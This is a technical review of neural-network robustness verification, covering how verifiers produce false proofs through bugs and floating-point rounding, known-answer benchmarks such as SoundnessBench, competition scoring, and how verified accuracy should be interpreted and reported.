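Verified accuracy is guaranteed to be a lower bound on robust accuracy only if the verifier is sound. Suppose a verifier reports proofs for 400 of 1,000 test images and leaves 200 unresolved, but 10 of the 400 images have adversarial examples. The reported verified accuracy is 40%, but the valid proofs support only 39%, and robust accuracy could be anywhere from 39% to 59%. The reported figure may still be below robust accuracy, since some unresolved images may be robust, but it is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

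A verifier based on correct mathematics can produce false proofs in three ways. Its code may contain a bug. Rounding in its calculations may turn a slightly negative bound into a positive one. Or the proof may hold for the verifier's model of the network but not for the software that people run.

False proofs are hard to notice until somebody finds an adversarial example for an image reported as verified. If verified accuracy exceeded attack accuracy on the same images, at least one proof would be false. But attack accuracy is often several points higher than verified accuracy, so a verifier could report many false proofs and still pass this check.

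### Networks with hidden counterexamples

Testing verifiers on queries with known answers can catch false proofs. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to have adversarial examples that attacks do not find. They started with random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers and randomly assigned each input one of two labels. For half of these inputs, they also picked a random point near the edge of the permitted set as the hidden counterexample.

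The training loss had two parts. The first trained the network to misclassify the chosen points, aiming for the wrong class to lead by at most 0.01, because a larger lead made the points easier for attacks to find. The second was ordinary adversarial training on all the inputs. These two aims conflict, and training against each new perturbation tended to undo the defence against earlier ones. Zhou, Shen and colleagues therefore kept the perturbations from the last 300 passes through the data and trained on all of them.

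They then attacked the finished networks with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. They dropped every query that an attack could refute, which left 206 of 260 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. On the two networks where they measured it, changing each input value by less than 0.001 on average was enough to make the network classify a counterexample correctly again. The permitted changes were hundreds of times larger, so an attack had to find a very small region within the permitted inputs.

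Any proof on these 206 queries is false. With a limit of 100 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported ten false proofs when splitting neurons, all on two networks with average pooling. The 2023 version of Marabou reported 29, 19 on transformers and ten on a network with a smooth activation function. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported none, but neither supports the transformers. No verifier reported a false proof on the fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without pooling, which accounted for 137 of the counterexamples.

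The pooling bug was in auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to compute bounds. Average pooling replaces each block of values with its average. The library computed bounds as if the distance between neighbouring blocks always equalled the block width, so it gave wrong bounds without warning when the two differed. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how Marabou works with an external solver, but nobody has confirmed the cause.

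The test is quick to run, taking at most six hours per verifier for all 206 queries at this time limit. But passing it is weak evidence of soundness, because a verifier that times out on every query also passes. The networks are also tiny, and the test can't reveal bugs in operations they don't contain.

The cases in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* are all known to be robust, so they can expose false counterexamples but not false proofs. They revealed an implementation bug and several problems with numerical tolerances in popular verifiers. The method in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, which the competition's Relusplitter benchmark uses, rewrites a network without changing the function it computes. A verifier that reports one version as robust and the other as not robust must therefore be wrong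 about one of them. This check works even when the right answer is unknown.

### Penalties in the 2026 competition

The 2025 competition included a version of SoundnessBench in which, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report, every query had a counterexample. A developer who knew this could have avoided penalties by making the tool never report a proof. The 2026 version has 60 queries on two networks, and only some of the queries have planted counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues give these results:

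| Verifier | Proved | Refuted | Penalties | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 530 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 440 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 210 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 140 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 140 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | −930 |

Each penalty deducts 150 points, the value of 15 correct answers. α,β-CROWN answered 59 of the 60 queries correctly but finished behind Vibecheck, which answered 53.

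The organisers penalise a tool for a false proof, but also for reporting a counterexample without supplying a valid one. Agate, a new verifier, received 955 penalties across the competition, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexample files invalid. The totals don't show which kind of error caused α,β-CROWN's single penalty or NeuralSAT's eight.

A second benchmark with known answers, SAT ReLU, consists of 100 networks that each encode a logical formula with up to 100 true-or-false variables. A network has a counterexample exactly when some assignment of the variables makes its formula true, and half of the formulas have such an assignment. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Vibecheck and a verifier called Bright answered all 100 queries correctly. But the networks have a single hidden layer and only ReLUs, so the benchmark doesn't test the verifiers' code for pooling or attention.

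### The disputed transformer count

On the benchmark of small vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, and α,β-CROWN came next with 123. The competition could not test ACT's claim because the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known adversarial examples and no tool found a counterexample for any of the rest. The designers warn that the benchmark may not reveal soundness problems.

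The organisers give full credit for a claimed proof unless another tool refutes it, so even an unsound method can earn credit. SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, searches a sample of inputs for extreme outputs and reports the property as proved if none of the outputs it finds violates it. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers still credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and gave it only two penalties. On the image-generation benchmark, it was credited with nine proofs, one more than any other tool.

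In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every query in the transformer benchmark, but the organisers later found its results unsound because of problems with an external solver.

None of this shows that ACT's count is false. The count is surprising, though, because ACT did much worse on other hard benchmarks. It proved 35 of the CIFAR-100 queries, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, and only one of the 50 provable SAT ReLU queries. On a benchmark of distorted MNIST digits, it received seven penalties, all on queries with real counterexamples, although these could again be for invalid counterexample files. But ACT may handle attention better than its rivals, and its developers describe a built-in check that compares its bounds with the network's outputs on sampled inputs, which should catch large errors. All 200 images may well be robust, since the designers' attacks failed on most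 of them, but ACT's method may still not have proved it.

A better test would be to run ACT on the two transformers that Zhou, Shen and colleagues trained, which have 20 hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN reported no false proofs on these. ACT didn't enter SoundnessBench in 2026, and that year's networks contain no attention. Until someone runs such a test, 123 is a safer figure than 200.

### Rounding

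Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round almost every result. The usual 32-bit floating-point format keeps about seven significant digits, so near 100 million, neighbouring numbers are 8 apart. Suppose a network computes a margin as

$$m = \big((z + 10^8) - 10^8\big) - 0.5, \qquad z = 1.$$

In exact arithmetic, the margin is 0.5, so the network predicts the correct class. In 32-bit arithmetic, $1 + 10^8$ rounds to $10^8$, subtracting $10^8$ leaves 0, and the margin is −0.5, so the network predicts the wrong class. If the software cancelled the two large numbers before adding $z$, the margin would be 0.5 again. The predicted label therefore depends on the order of the additions, which can differ between chips and software libraries.

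Rounding can also break properties that seem obvious. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, an activation function equal to $x/(|x|+1)$. In exact arithmetic it never decreases as $x$ increases. In 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at $x = 15$ to about 0.93749994 at $x = 15.0000029$. They also note that ONNX, the standard file format for exchanging networks, doesn't specify the implementation in enough detail to determine whether such properties hold. A proof about an ONNX file therefore covers an idealised network, and is even weaker evidence about a copy converted to 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

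The verifier's own calculations have the same problem. For scores around 10, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about a millionth apart, so if the verifier computes a lower bound of one millionth, the true bound could be negative. Branch and bound would then discard a subproblem that may contain a counterexample.

### False certificates from a formally verified program

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether rounding matters in practice. He used a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that relies on a Lipschitz constant $L$, an upper limit on how much the margin can change per unit of distance. It certifies an image with margin $m(x)$ at a Euclidean radius $\epsilon$ if, for every rival class,

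$$m(x) > L\,\epsilon.$$

The certifier uses exact fractions, and its developers formally proved the program correct. But its guarantee assumes that the network also runs in exact arithmetic.

Murray first looked for false certificates at any radius. He took points very close to the boundary between two classes and found 30 for each of three networks, at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. He then searched at the networks' usual radii, from 0.141 to 0.3, using only images that an ordinary 8-bit file can store, and found none. He calls these networks naturally trained, meaning that nobody had tampered with the weights, but their training was designed for Lipschitz certification, so the result doesn't cover standard-trained networks.

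The result changes if an attacker controls the weights. Murray added one million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and adjusted the next layer to cancel it, much as in the example above. Clean accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found an adversarial image within the radius. The same change produced at least 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing images, and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of the certificates there).

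In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to these networks. They distinguish theoretical soundness, which covers the network's exact output, from practical soundness, which covers the output of the deployed software, and argue that practical soundness takes much more computation to achieve.

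Manino and colleagues write that rounding errors are large enough to invalidate many existing safety proofs. Murray's search at the usual radii suggests that this is too pessimistic for untampered networks with a cautious certifier, whose bounds usually have enough slack to absorb these errors. Complete verifiers have less slack because their bounds are tighter, and earlier studies have found that they produced false proofs. The risk is probably greatest when the radius is very close to an image's critical radius, where the true margin is almost zero.

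### Verifying the code instead

Proving properties of the program that actually runs would avoid the mismatch. General software verifiers, which developers already use on C code such as device drivers, can reason about floating-point numbers. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 C programs with known answers. The programs range from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters.

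On average, the tools gave correct answers for 11% of the programs, incorrect answers for 3%, and no answer for the rest, so roughly one in five of their answers was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Supplying the code for mathematical functions such as tanh, which the tools do not fully support, made little difference. At present, these tools would add more soundness errors than they remove.

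### Which counterexamples count

Rounding also makes it harder to decide whether a counterexample is valid. Before 2026, the competition accepted counterexamples that exceeded the input limits by a small tolerance. Suppose a network is robust around an image up to a radius of 0.10005, and the query uses a radius of 0.1. A correct verifier will prove the query. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, another tool could submit a counterexample at 0.10008, and both answers would count as correct even though they contradict each other.

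Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026, under which a counterexample must satisfy the original input limits exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program and check the output. If the output misses the required condition by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise tools that reported a proof. This prevents the tolerance from causing a robust query to be counted as refuted. Some borderline cases remain unsettled, because the reference program also rounds and a different program could give a different answer.

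### Checking an individual proof

Known-answer tests check the verifier. The simplest way to also check the proofs behind a particular verified accuracy is to run a second verifier and count only the images that both verify. This can take twice the computing time or more, and it lowers the verified accuracy whenever the second verifier is weaker. On the transformer benchmark, α,β-CROWN could confirm at most 123 of ACT's 200 claims. The two verifiers should also share as little code as possible. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on false proofs because both relied on auto_LiRPA.

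A user can also run strong attacks on every image the verifier has proved robust. Attacks on the deployed software can catch all three kinds of error, since any adversarial example they find is a real failure of that software. But a failed attack does not show that a proof is valid, because about five million PGD steps per query failed to find the hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench.

A verifier with sound arithmetic rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and may also allow for rounding in the network itself. These allowances add up, and Murray found that GPUPoly, part of an older verifier, ERAN, that accounts for rounding in the network, could prove almost nothing on four of five image networks in 32-bit arithmetic. His own certifier computes a limit on how far rounding can move the outputs and requires the margin to exceed $L\epsilon$ by enough to cover it. It takes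 milliseconds per image and loses little verified accuracy except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recover most of the loss. It works only for fully connected networks and relies on a Lipschitz constant, so it can't replace branch and bound on the networks that are hardest to verify. PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound in floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but it uses a GPU for larger networks.

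Machine-checkable proofs would remove the need to trust the search program. For branch and bound, the verifier could save its tree of splits and, for each final subproblem, the slopes and multipliers that made the bound positive. A much simpler program could then check that the subproblems cover every permitted input and recompute each bound in exact arithmetic, without repeating the search for good slopes.

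The main drawback of these proofs is their size. If half of the 510,000 branches that β-CROWN averaged on the small CIFAR-10 network were final subproblems, and each needed a thousand 4-byte numbers, the proof for a single query would take about a gigabyte. Zhou, Shen and colleagues also note that existing proof-producing methods work only with particular verifiers. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs from every competitor as a longer-term goal.

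Even a checked proof covers only the statement it proves. The certifier by Tobler and colleagues had a formal correctness proof, but the proof assumed exact arithmetic, and Murray found that the certifier issued false certificates as a result. Murray proved his own theory in Rocq, a program that checks each logical step, but his proofs rest on some unproved assumptions about matrices. The certifier he tested is a separate Python program that nobody has formally verified.

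## What a verified accuracy says about the network

A network with higher verified accuracy than another may still be less robust, even if every proof is valid. Robust accuracy depends only on the test images, the radius and the function the network computes. Verified accuracy also depends on the verifier, its time limit and its hardware, and it can differ between two sets of weights that compute the same function.

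### Two networks in an uncertain order

Kaulen trained two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 for the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues report a verified accuracy of 66.04% for CNN-7 and 60.28% for the wide version, but α,β-CROWN timed out on 658 of the 10,000 test images with CNN-7 and on 1,433 with the wide version.

The refuted shares are almost equal, so the wide network could be the more robust one. This assumes that every timeout was on a correctly classified image. The assumption is fairly safe, because a misclassified image is its own counterexample, and a verifier can refute robustness there by running the network once.

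Let $V$ be the verified accuracy, $U$ the unresolved share of the test set, and $p$ the fraction of unresolved images that are in fact robust. Then

$$\text{robust accuracy} = V + pU.$$

If $p$ is the same for both networks, the wide one is more robust whenever

$$p \;>\; \frac{66.04 - 60.28}{14.33 - 6.58} \;\approx\; 0.74.$$

Nobody knows $p$, but it could well be that high. On another CIFAR-10 network from certified training, Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD had missed adversarial examples for only 1.6% of images at this radius. If PGD missed about as many among the wide network's timeouts, that network's robust accuracy is roughly 73.0%, above CNN-7's maximum of 72.62%.

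Results on a competition benchmark support the same conclusion. Kaulen picked 60 queries, many of them slow, about these two networks and four similar ones. SuperSimple, which can refute a query only with a PGD attack, refuted 11. α,β-CROWN also refuted 11, presumably the same ones, and proved 27 of the rest. Branch and bound therefore seems to have produced many proofs and no new counterexamples. The 22 queries that α,β-CROWN left open may still have counterexamples, since an adversarial example in a very small region is hard to find. Still, verified accuracy may well rank the two networks in the wrong order.

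The same calculation works for any two networks tested at the same radius. The last two rows below use the *Beta-CROWN* figures for networks without certified training, with attack accuracy as the upper limit.

| Networks, higher verified accuracy first | Training | First network's robust accuracy | Second network's robust accuracy | Order reverses if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255: CNN-7, wide CNN-7 | Certified | 66.04–72.62% | 60.28–74.61% | 74% |
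| CIFAR-10, 8/255: CNN-7, wide CNN-7 | Certified | 35.49–36.83% | 34.60–35.92% | Never |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: wide CNN-7, CNN-7 | Certified | 28.35–32.36% | 27.81–30.17% | Never |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255: ConvBig, CNN-B-Adv | Adversarial | 51.6–55.0% | 46.5–65.0% | 34% |
| MNIST, 0.026: five layers of 100, eight layers of 100 | Standard | 69.9–84.2% | 62.0–82.0% | Never |

All five pairs of intervals overlap, so none of these rankings is certain. "Never" means only that the second network stays behind whenever $p$ is the same for both networks. ConvBig's lead over CNN-B-Adv is the least secure, because it disappears if just over a third of the unresolved images are robust. CNN-B-Adv's figures also come from only 200 images, which adds sampling error.

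### What the timeouts cost

α,β-CROWN spent 1,433 × 1,000 = 1,433,000 seconds on the wide network's timeouts, or about 398 hours. One machine working through them in sequence would need 16.6 days, and at the end it would have neither proved nor refuted a single one of those images. The timeouts on all six of Kaulen's networks add up to almost 35 days. For comparison, the time limits of all 3,618 queries in the 2026 competition add up to 147.5 hours.

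The queries are independent, so a hundred machines could run the wide network's timed-out queries in four hours, but the total computation would be the same. Raising the time limit to 2,000 seconds could double that computation, and nobody can predict how many more images the verifier would resolve.

Verification time affects which networks researchers verify. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tried 300 training configurations for each method and task. If every resulting network had as many timeouts as the wide network, the timeouts alone would take more than 13 years on one machine. They therefore guided the search with a fast incomplete verifier and ran complete verification only on selected networks. This search probably favours networks that are easy to bound, since a robust network that needs many splits would score badly.

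The time limit can also change the result for a fixed network. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 42 of Kaulen's 60 benchmark queries within 1,000 seconds each. In the competition, where the limits averaged six minutes, it solved 38. At least four queries went from solved to unresolved, although the networks, images and radii were the same. The shorter limit is the most likely reason, but the settings and hardware may also have differed.

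Recording how long each proof took makes a result less dependent on one time limit. Suppose a verifier proves 6,000 of 10,000 images within 1,000 seconds each, and 5,700 of those within 100 seconds. A reader with only 100 seconds per image can then expect a verified accuracy of 57% without running the verifier again. This fails for verifiers whose procedure depends on the time limit, such as the version of β-CROWN that spends up to 80% of the limit on mixed-integer programming before it starts to branch.

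### Stopping hopeless queries early

A verifier that could recognise timeouts in advance would save most of the time it spends on them. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) trained classifiers to do this in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*. At regular checkpoints, their program pauses the verifier and collects measurements of the query. Some stay fixed, such as the correct class's lead on the original image, the margin an attack reached and the number of unstable neurons. Others track progress, such as the current bounds, the number of branches and the fraction of branches already proved.

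A separate classifier for each checkpoint then estimates whether the verifier will fail to finish in the remaining time. If the classifier's confidence in a timeout reaches a threshold set by the user, the program stops the run and returns "unknown". A threshold of 0.5 saves the most time, while 0.99 stops a run only when the classifier rates a timeout as nearly certain.

The method reduced total running time by 64% on average while solving a comparable number of queries. The same reduction would cut the wide network's 398 hours to about 143. But collecting training data for the classifiers requires first running the verifier on a set of queries up to the full time limit, so the method saves time overall only when there are many more queries to check.

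Kaulen, König and Hoos warn that stopping solvable queries could lead to inaccurate conclusions about a network's robustness. An early stop can leave an image unresolved that would have been proved robust, which lowers the verified accuracy, though it can't make a sound proof false. If the classifier stops solvable queries more often on one network than on another, it can even change how the two rank by verified accuracy. Reporting the interval avoids the problem if early stops count as unresolved, because the interval then becomes wider but still contains the true robust accuracy.

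### Same network, different verifier

Kaulen, König and Hoos also ran three branch-and-bound verifiers on the same queries before adding early termination. Two of them, VeriNet and Oval, are older alternatives to α,β-CROWN. The table gives the share of queries each verifier solved, with its total GPU time in brackets.

| Network | Queries | α,β-CROWN | VeriNet | Oval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers of 100 | 960 | 90.4% (31 h) | 60.4% (67 h) | 44.8% (91 h) |
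| Eight layers of 100 | 947 | 81.0% (41 h) | 52.9% (77 h) | 40.9% (95 h) |
| ConvBig | 929 | 98.8% (1.5 h) | 93.4% (11 h) | 90.6% (15 h) |
| ConvSmall | 980 | 99.9% (1.3 h) | 95.0% (12 h) | 97.8% (6 h) |

The first two networks are almost certainly the standard-trained MNIST networks in the previous table, since clean accuracies of 96.0% and 94.7% on 1,000 images would leave exactly 960 and 947 queries. On the five-layer network, Oval solved less than half as many queries as α,β-CROWN and used almost three times as much GPU time, because each unsolved query runs until the time limit. A query also counts as solved when the verifier finds a counterexample, so these percentages aren't verified accuracies. But all three verifiers start with an attack, so differences this large probably come mostly from proofs.

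The ranking of the verifiers also changes from network to network. Oval solved fewer queries than VeriNet on three of these networks but more on ConvSmall. Testing with only one of them could therefore make one network look better or worse relative to another.

The results on Kaulen's 60 competition queries vary even more. α,β-CROWN proved 27, Vibecheck 22, NeuralSAT 16 and PyRAT 6. SuperSimple, which computes bounds without branching, proved none. A new version of the same verifier can also change the count. Zhou, Brix and colleagues added inferred cutting planes to α,β-CROWN and increased the number of queries it could verify across a wide range of benchmarks.

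Comparisons between papers can therefore mix improvements in training with improvements in verification. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos report better trade-offs than earlier papers on certified training, but they measured verified accuracy with α,β-CROWN. They say the earlier papers used Oval or MN-BaB, another branch-and-bound verifier. Better tuning of the training settings may explain most of the gain, but some of it could come from the verifier.

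### Same function, different weights

ReluSplitter gives the clearest evidence that verified accuracy depends on more than the function a network computes. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* introduced the tool, and the competition's Relusplitter benchmark uses it to replace always-active neurons with unstable ones without changing the network's outputs.

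For a neuron whose input $z$ is always positive, ReluSplitter can use any offset $\tau$ within the range of $z$, any positive factor $s$ and any negative factor $r$:

$$z = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}\big(s(z - \tau)\big)}{s} + \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}\big(r(z - \tau)\big)}{r} + \tau.$$

One of the two fractions is always zero, and the other equals $z - \tau$.

In the paper's worked example, the original input is $z = x_1 + x_2 + 1$, which lies between 3 and 7. With an offset of 4.5 and factors of 1 and −1, the inputs to the two new neurons range from −1.5 to 2.5 and from −2.5 to 1.5, so both neurons are unstable. The example network goes from two unstable neurons to four, which raises the number of possible combinations of active and inactive states from 4 to 16.

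The split network is also larger, which could slow a verifier by itself. The experiment therefore includes a control version of every network, with the same number of extra neurons but weights that add no instability. The verifiers could solve all the original queries within a short time limit. The slowdown below is the extra time divided by the original time, so a value of 1 means that a query took twice as long.

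| Queries | Verifier | Control, mean | Split, mean | Split, median | Split, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected (41) | α,β-CROWN | 0.07 | 11.61 | 0.10 | 148.78 |
| | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 5.39 | 0.29 | 65.16 |
| | nnenum | 0.58 | 6.49 | 3.73 | 53.66 |
| | Marabou | −0.23 | 5.59 | 0.72 | 19.04 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional (86) | α,β-CROWN | 0.12 | 1.99 | 0.87 | 25.16 |
| | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 8.83 | 1.63 | 44.52 |
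| CIFAR-10, residual (67) | α,β-CROWN | 3.05 | 6.23 | 0.06 | 185.23 |
| | NeuralSAT | 0.07 | 3.94 | 0.88 | 78.40 |

The medians are much lower than the means because many queries were trivial and most of their time went to loading the software. Harder queries slowed down far more. The true effect is larger than the table shows, because a query that times out is counted as finishing at the time limit.

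No verifier gave contradictory answers to two versions of the same query, so only timeouts would change a verified accuracy. All four verifiers solved all 41 original MNIST queries. On the split versions, with three times as long per query, NeuralSAT still solved all 41, while nnenum left one unsolved, α,β-CROWN three and Marabou 13. Marabou's solved share fell from 100% to 68%, although the split networks compute exactly the same functions as the originals. On the CIFAR-10 networks, 55 split queries timed out for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT, and only seven of them finished under a new 20-minute limit.

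Rewriting the network also made some queries easier or harder in the control versions, which add no unstable neurons. Marabou solved the MNIST controls faster than the originals. α,β-CROWN timed out on some of the residual controls even though it solved both the original and the split version quickly, which helps explain its mean control slowdown of 3.05.

Standard training can accidentally make a network hard to verify in ways similar to deliberate changes, because it doesn't penalize redundant structures such as pairs of neurons whose effects cancel. ReluSplitter measures how much such structural differences can affect verification when the network's function is fixed, but it doesn't show how common they are in ordinary networks.

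### A guarantee or a joint score?

People commonly interpret verified accuracy either as a conservative guarantee about the network or as a joint score for the network, the verifier and the computing budget. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos define certified accuracy as the share of inputs on which complete verification finds the network provably robust. This wording suggests a property of the network, and with unlimited time and exact arithmetic it would be one, because verified accuracy would equal robust accuracy. The choice of interpretation matters only when some images remain unresolved, and it matters more as their number grows.

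The main argument for the guarantee interpretation is that a sound proof is valid regardless of how the verifier found it. The wide CNN-7 gives the right answer throughout the permitted set on at least 60.28% of the test images, and no stronger attack can lower that figure. A more thorough attack can lower attack accuracy, and one more than halved it for a network on RobustBench.

A user who needs proofs can also reasonably treat an unresolved image as a failure, because a network that is robust but impossible to verify can't satisfy a rule that requires proofs. Kaulen similarly writes, in his description of the competition benchmark, that better certified training has limited practical value if the guarantees take too much computation to establish. By this standard, CNN-7 is better than the wide network, since it has about 576 more proofs on the same images.

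The guarantee interpretation therefore supports using verified accuracy as a minimum. If a buyer requires proofs for at least 65% of a fixed test set at 2/255, CNN-7 passes and the wide network fails, regardless of which is more robust. The interpretation doesn't support the claim that the 39.72% of images not verified for the wide network are unsafe. Attacks or the verifier refuted only 10.76%, and the network misclassified another 14.63% before any perturbation.

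Verified accuracy can be read as a joint score for the network and the verifier, because it can change while the network's robustness stays the same. A better verifier or a longer time limit can raise it, and rewriting the network, as ReluSplitter does, can lower it. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* reports cases where verifiers timed out on networks known to be robust, so a failed proof does not necessarily mean the network has a weakness.

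Using verified accuracy as a target can also distort research. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos excluded "uninteresting" configurations from their search, including those with high clean accuracy and extremely low verified accuracy. They note that SABR and MTL-IBP produce such networks when their settings reduce them to plain adversarial training. Excluding them is sensible in a study of certified training, but some of the excluded networks could have high robust accuracy that current verifiers can't prove.

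Verified accuracy is a joint score, so it is useful for comparing verifiers on a fixed set of networks and images, or for comparing complete systems, each made up of a training method, a verifier and a budget. It also helps predict how a system that verifies every new input would perform. If such a system allowed 1,000 seconds per image and the new images resembled the test set, it should issue a valid certificate for a correct label on about 66% of images with CNN-7 and 60% with the wide network. For this purpose, the figure should include the verifier's failures, because they would affect the system's users too.

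Under either interpretation, verified accuracy alone is not enough to rank networks by robustness. Ranking them requires either intervals that don't overlap or a good reason to think that $p$ is on the right side of the reversal point. The problem is most serious when the networks were trained differently, because certified training reduces both the unresolved share and the number of adversarial examples.

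### Reporting checklist

Readers need to know how a result was obtained to judge which of these uses it supports. Most competition entrants list the exact version of their code, and the organisers specify the three types of machine available to entrants. Papers that report verified accuracies could also give the code version and machine type. The last column applies the checklist to the wide CNN-7, using Ladner and colleagues' published figures.

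| Item | What to report | Wide CNN-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | The largest change to each input value, and the scale of those values | 2/255 |
| Sample | The number of images, how the authors chose them, and whether misclassified images count | 10,000 test images |
| Training | Standard, adversarial or certified, with the method and training radius | Certified (MTL-IBP) |
| Clean accuracy | Share of the whole sample | 85.37% |
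| Attack accuracy | Share of the whole sample, with the attack's steps and restarts | Missing |
| Verified accuracy | Share of the whole sample, with the time each proof took if possible | 60.28% |
| Unresolved share | Share of the whole sample, including early stops, crashes and memory failures | 14.33% |
| Verifier version | The exact release, its settings and any external solver | α,β-CROWN with standard settings; version missing |
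| Hardware | Processor, GPU and memory | Missing |
| Time limit | Seconds per image, and any rule for stopping early | 1,000 seconds |
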